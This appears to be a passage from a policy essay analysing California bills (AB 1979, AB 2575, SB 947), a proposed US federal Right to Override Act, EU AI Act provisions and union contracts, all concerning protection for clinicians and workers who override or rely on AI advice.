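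The same analysis quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Mia Bonta, arguing that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% with support from a systematically biased model. That is a good reason to worry about AI in hospitals, but AB 1979 does little about it, because clinicians who believe a biased model won't use their authority to reject its advice.

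### What AB 2575 would have added

AB 2575 would have barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI system's output. The protection would have covered workers, licensed or not, who were providing direct patient care and using professional judgement within their scope of practice.

The final text was narrower than the version the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in April. The April version protected people who overrode or followed "technology", a term that included ordinary software. It also covered decision systems based on clinical guidelines. The final version covered only AI systems that infer their outputs from the information they receive, so it might not have covered fixed-rule drug warnings like those in the Seoul emergency department. Lawmakers also removed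 a requirement to give staff detailed information about each tool, including a notice that they could override it.

Employers could still have required workers to meet the standard of care and follow written policies, but the final text excluded any policy that required a worker "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" the AI. Without this exclusion, a hospital could have avoided the ban by writing a policy that required workers to follow the AI.

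Melissa Beebe, the nurse with the false sepsis alert, believed that her hospital required a blood test for every flagged patient. Under AB 2575, she could have argued that this rule required deference to the software. The hospital might have replied that the rule was an ordinary treatment protocol triggered by an alert. Beebe's argument seems better, because the rule as she understood it did not let her reject the alert. If the hospital had instead required the test for any patient with a high fever and low blood pressure, the bill would not have excused a nurse who skipped it, because the rule would have been based on patients' symptoms.

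The bill would have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue the employer. Temporary relief could spare a nurse months without pay while waiting for a decision. The bill did not give workers a new right to sue.

### Discipline for an override and a missed check

The word "solely" would have made many cases hard to win. Suppose a nurse examines a patient and dismisses a sepsis alert, then misses a temperature check that the hospital's protocol requires. The hospital suspends her and cites both the override and the missed check.

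California's general whistleblower law uses a test that is easier for workers to meet than the one in AB 2575. An employee must show that reporting a suspected violation contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The table applies both tests to the nurse's suspension.

| Hospital's real reason for the suspension | "Solely" test in AB 2575 | Contributing-factor test |
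|---|---|---|
| Only the override, with the missed check as an excuse | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Mostly the override, partly the missed check | Probably lawful | Unlawful unless the hospital proves it would have suspended her anyway |
| Only the missed check | Lawful | Lawful |

In the middle case, colleagues who miss one check normally get a verbal warning, so the override explains why the nurse was suspended instead. She would probably still lose under AB 2575 because the missed check was one of the reasons for the suspension. She could argue that the extra punishment was based solely on the override, but the bill did not settle whether the Labor Commissioner could consider that part of the punishment separately.

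Her best chance would be to show that the missed check was an excuse. On a busy ward, an employer who searches through a shift will often find some small mistake to cite. But if 20 colleagues had missed similar checks that month and none had been suspended, the hospital's explanation would look weak. A nurse may not be able to get those records herself, so the outcome would depend largely on how thoroughly the Commissioner investigated.

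One argument for the stricter wording is that, under a looser test, a nurse who repeatedly neglected patients could point to a recent override whenever the hospital disciplined her, and the hospital would have to prove that the override made no difference. The April committee analysis described a ban on retaliation "based on" an override, without the word "solely". Lawmakers could have limited weak complaints with a less strict test, for example by protecting workers whenever the override was the main reason for the punishment.

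### Protecting reliance as well as overrides

AB 2575 also protected workers who relied on the AI. This seems fair, since a nurse who reasonably follows a tool her hospital chose should not take all the blame when it fails. But this protection could have weakened the bill's effect on overrides.

The model used earlier compares the blame for wrongly following the AI (*F*) with the blame for wrongly overriding it (*O*) plus the burden of the override procedure (*c*). The table shows what might happen if a ban on retaliation halved the blame professionals expect.

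| Effect of the law | *F* | *O* | *c* | How sure the professional must be that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10 | 10 | 2 | 60% |
| Halves blame for overriding | 10 | 5 | 2 | about 47% |
| Halves blame for overriding and following | 5 | 5 | 2 | 70% |
| Halves both and removes the extra procedure | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

If the law reduces blame both for following AI advice and for overriding it, the effort of overriding matters more by comparison, so professionals might override less often than before. If the law protects only overrides, it could encourage professionals to reject advice that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The best result in this example comes from protecting both choices and making them equally easy.

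AB 2575 might not have made overriding an alert as easy as following it. If a hospital had required every nurse to complete a ten-minute form before overriding an alert, the requirement probably would not have counted as retaliation against any of them. Some nurses might have argued that the form discriminated against workers who override, but the bill did not say whether such procedures were allowed.

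### The veto

Newsom objected that the ban on retaliation would have required the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill's drafters had tried to avoid this problem by having the Commissioner decide whether an employer had retaliated, but not whether the worker had met the standard of care. The decision also would not have settled any malpractice case or licensing dispute.

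This division would work in the case of the missed temperature check. The Commissioner could compare the nurse's suspension with the treatment of her colleagues without knowing much medicine. It would work less well if the hospital said it had punished the nurse because the override was dangerous. The Commissioner would then have to judge whether that was true or take the hospital's word for it. If the Commissioner always believed the hospital, the ban would protect almost nobody, since an employer could describe any override it disliked as poor care.

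Newsom therefore raised a real difficulty, but lawmakers could address it without abandoning the ban by letting the Commissioner ask an independent clinician whether a reasonable nurse might have made the same decision. That would take time and money, but the Commissioner would need such advice only in disputes about the quality of the override.

The vetoed bill would also have banned the superseding-cause defence, which developers and hospitals could use to escape liability by blaming a clinician for not overriding the AI. Under the bill's final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, they could still have argued that the clinician shared the blame and shown that they had warned users about the system's limits. Nonalgorithmic points out that the veto message does not discuss this part of the bill, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

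The veto left in place a California law that bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about patient safety. If a facility that knows about a complaint punishes the employee within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility can show otherwise. National Nurses United therefore overstated the change when it said the veto gives hospital corporations "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence", in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

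That law protects complaints, however, and an override does not necessarily count as one. A nurse who dismisses an unsafe alert and says nothing may have no protection under it. If she also reports the alert as a danger to patients, she has a stronger case, and the hospital has a chance to fix the software.

### SB 947 and discipline by software

California's SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, partly because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools, HR Dive reports.

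SB 947 concerns how an employer decides on a punishment, so it would not protect a worker who disagrees with AI. Suppose a hospital's software counts each nurse's overrides and automatically issues a warning after the tenth. Under SB 947, the hospital could not rely on the software's decision alone. But a manager could review the warning and uphold it because the nurse overrides too many alerts. SB 947 would not apply if a manager noticed the overrides and punished the nurse without using software.

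AB 2575 would probably not have covered the naviHealth case managers, because they managed insurance coverage instead of providing direct patient care. They said they risked discipline for letting patients stay longer than an algorithm predicted, and their managers enforced that target. Even a strong law on clinical overrides can fail to cover professionals whose decisions determine whether patients receive care.

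As it passed through the legislature, SB 947 lost an appeals process for workers, their right to sue to make an employer comply, and its coverage of contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). An appeal would have let a worker who was punished for an override explain it to someone who could reverse the punishment. Without an appeals process, a worker has to depend on the employer's procedures or persuade the state to act.

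### The arguments of unions, hospitals and developers

Unions argue that professionals need protection because employers are already pressing them to follow AI. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other health workers said their bosses expected them "to follow the output". Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. The association sponsored AB 1979 and AB 2575.

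In April, when AB 2575 still contained the detailed disclosure requirements, its opponents included the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. The bill protected clinical judgement, but many physicians run practices that would have had to comply with it. The April version would have required a practice to describe a new tool's data, testing and limitations to staff at least 90 days before first using it.

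In their letters to lawmakers, many opponents agreed that AI should support licensed professionals. They disagreed with the unions less over who should decide than over whether clinicians should be able to enforce that principle against their employers. Hospitals have reason to worry about giving clinicians that power. Treatment protocols often work because staff follow them consistently, and managers need to act when someone repeatedly dismisses correct alerts. Under AB 2575, a nurse whose override had harmed a patient might have brought a retaliation complaint even if the hospital had a good reason to discipline her.

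Epic, a major supplier of electronic health records, and the technology industry group TechNet opposed the July version of AB 1979. Kaiser Permanente, the California Hospital Association and the Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, opposed it unless amended. Developers have reason to fear vague duties to preserve judgement, because hospitals may ask them to redesign software without knowing which design the law requires. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint about SB 947, saying its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make compliance difficult.

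Vague rules can also harm workers. A nurse cannot safely rely on a right to independent judgement if nobody can tell her whether it covers skipping a test. A clear rule, such as one that lets a nurse delay a test after examining the patient and notifying a physician, would help both the nurse and the developer.

In 2026, Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills on unions' list (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He rejected AB 2575 and a bill to restrict AI in mental health care.

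Neither side has good evidence about how a ban on retaliation would affect patients. A ban might lead nurses to reject more false alerts, more true ones, or both. Researchers could compare hospitals in California with hospitals elsewhere that use the same software, before and after AB 1979 takes effect. They would need to check what happened to patients both when nurses overrode alerts and when they accepted them.

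### The federal Right to Override Act

Senator Ed Markey's Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in October 2025, goes further than AB 2575. Besides protecting health professionals who override AI, it provides for training, committees that include workers, limits on sharing data that identifies who overrode the AI, and a private right to sue.

The right to sue would partly answer Newsom's objection. Judges and juries in malpractice cases already use expert testimony to decide whether a clinician met professional standards, and a court could hear the same kind of evidence about an override. A law could also offer a complaint to a labour agency that investigates without charge, which a nurse who has lost her income may prefer because lawsuits are slow and expensive.

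The limits on sharing data address the kind of pressure staff described at the Allegheny hotline, where managers discussed override rates each month. A hospital could still learn from pooled figures that nurses were rejecting most of a tool's alerts. Managers would find it harder to single out a nurse with a high override rate, though the limits could also hide a nurse who often dismissed correct alerts. One solution would be to let a small clinical review team see names when patients may be in danger, while withholding them from managers who set pay or targets.

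Before any dispute arises, a committee could examine alerts that staff often reject and recommend that the hospital adjust or remove them. Training could also show nurses how to override a tool and what kinds of errors it makes, though the Pakistani trial suggests that training alone won't stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice.

The Senate has not passed the bill. It will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A senator would then have to reintroduce it, and the process would start over.

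### Authority without a ban on retaliation in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overrides between the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and safely interrupt its operation. Suppliers must also enable overseers to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

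Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles depend on each other, because a loan officer can reverse a refusal only if the bank's software has an override function and the bank allows the officer to use it.

A bank might still comply without giving that officer much power. It could name a supervisor as the overseer and require the officer to send every disagreement to them. The supervisor would then have the authority that Article 26 requires, but might not be the person who had met the applicant and learned about her hospital bill. The bank would also have to give the supervisor enough support to do the job, since someone reviewing 300 disputed refusals in a day would have little chance of noticing the mistakes.

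Neither article applies in practice yet. The EU has postponed the main requirements for uses such as credit scoring and hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. As with the right to an explanation, many systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The two articles do not ban retaliation against someone who overrides an AI. If an employee were punished the first time she overrode one, she could argue that her employer had never given her real authority to do so. A national authority that agreed could fine the employer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). But the fine would not restore her job, and she would have to rely on national employment law for that.

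Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee who reports that her bank forbids all overrides could qualify, but one who only rejects a credit score probably could not, because she has made a decision about a customer rather than reported a breach.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 directly protects people who override automated decisions, but only at digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app. These companies must employ people with the authority to override automated decisions about workers, and Article 10 protects those people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

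This protection covers few of the professionals who use AI, and national courts have yet to show how well it works. But it shows that lawmakers can give people the authority to override AI and also ban punishing them for using that authority. The AI Act could have given similar protection to a radiologist or loan officer whose employer assigns them to oversee a high-risk system.

### Clauses in union contracts

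A union can negotiate protection for its members without waiting for a new law. The nurses at Keck Medicine of USC, for example, demanded to bargain over software that seemed to leave less room for their judgement. A contract can also regulate procedures that a ban on retaliation would not cover. It could require the same form whether a worker follows or overrides an alert, or bar managers from using individual override rates in performance reviews.

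A contract clause stating that technology will not replace nurses' judgement has the same weakness as AB 1979, because it does not specify what a nurse may do when an alert seems wrong. A more useful clause would bar employers from disciplining a nurse who overrides an alert in good faith after examining the patient, unless the decision was clearly unsafe. It would also specify who decides whether it was unsafe, perhaps a panel of clinicians chosen by both sides.

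US union contracts commonly require "just cause" for discipline and let an independent arbitrator settle disputes. An arbitrator could ask whether the charges over the override and the missed temperature check were each justified, and whether a suspension was proportionate. If the override was reasonable and other nurses received a warning for missing a check, the arbitrator could often reduce the suspension to a warning. The nurse would not need to prove that the override was the hospital's sole reason for the suspension.

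Union contracts protect only the people they cover, and their value depends on whether the union takes up the case. US labour law does not require private employers to bargain with supervisors. At a workplace like the Allegheny hotline, a contract might therefore protect the worker who asks to override but not the supervisor who has to approve the override.
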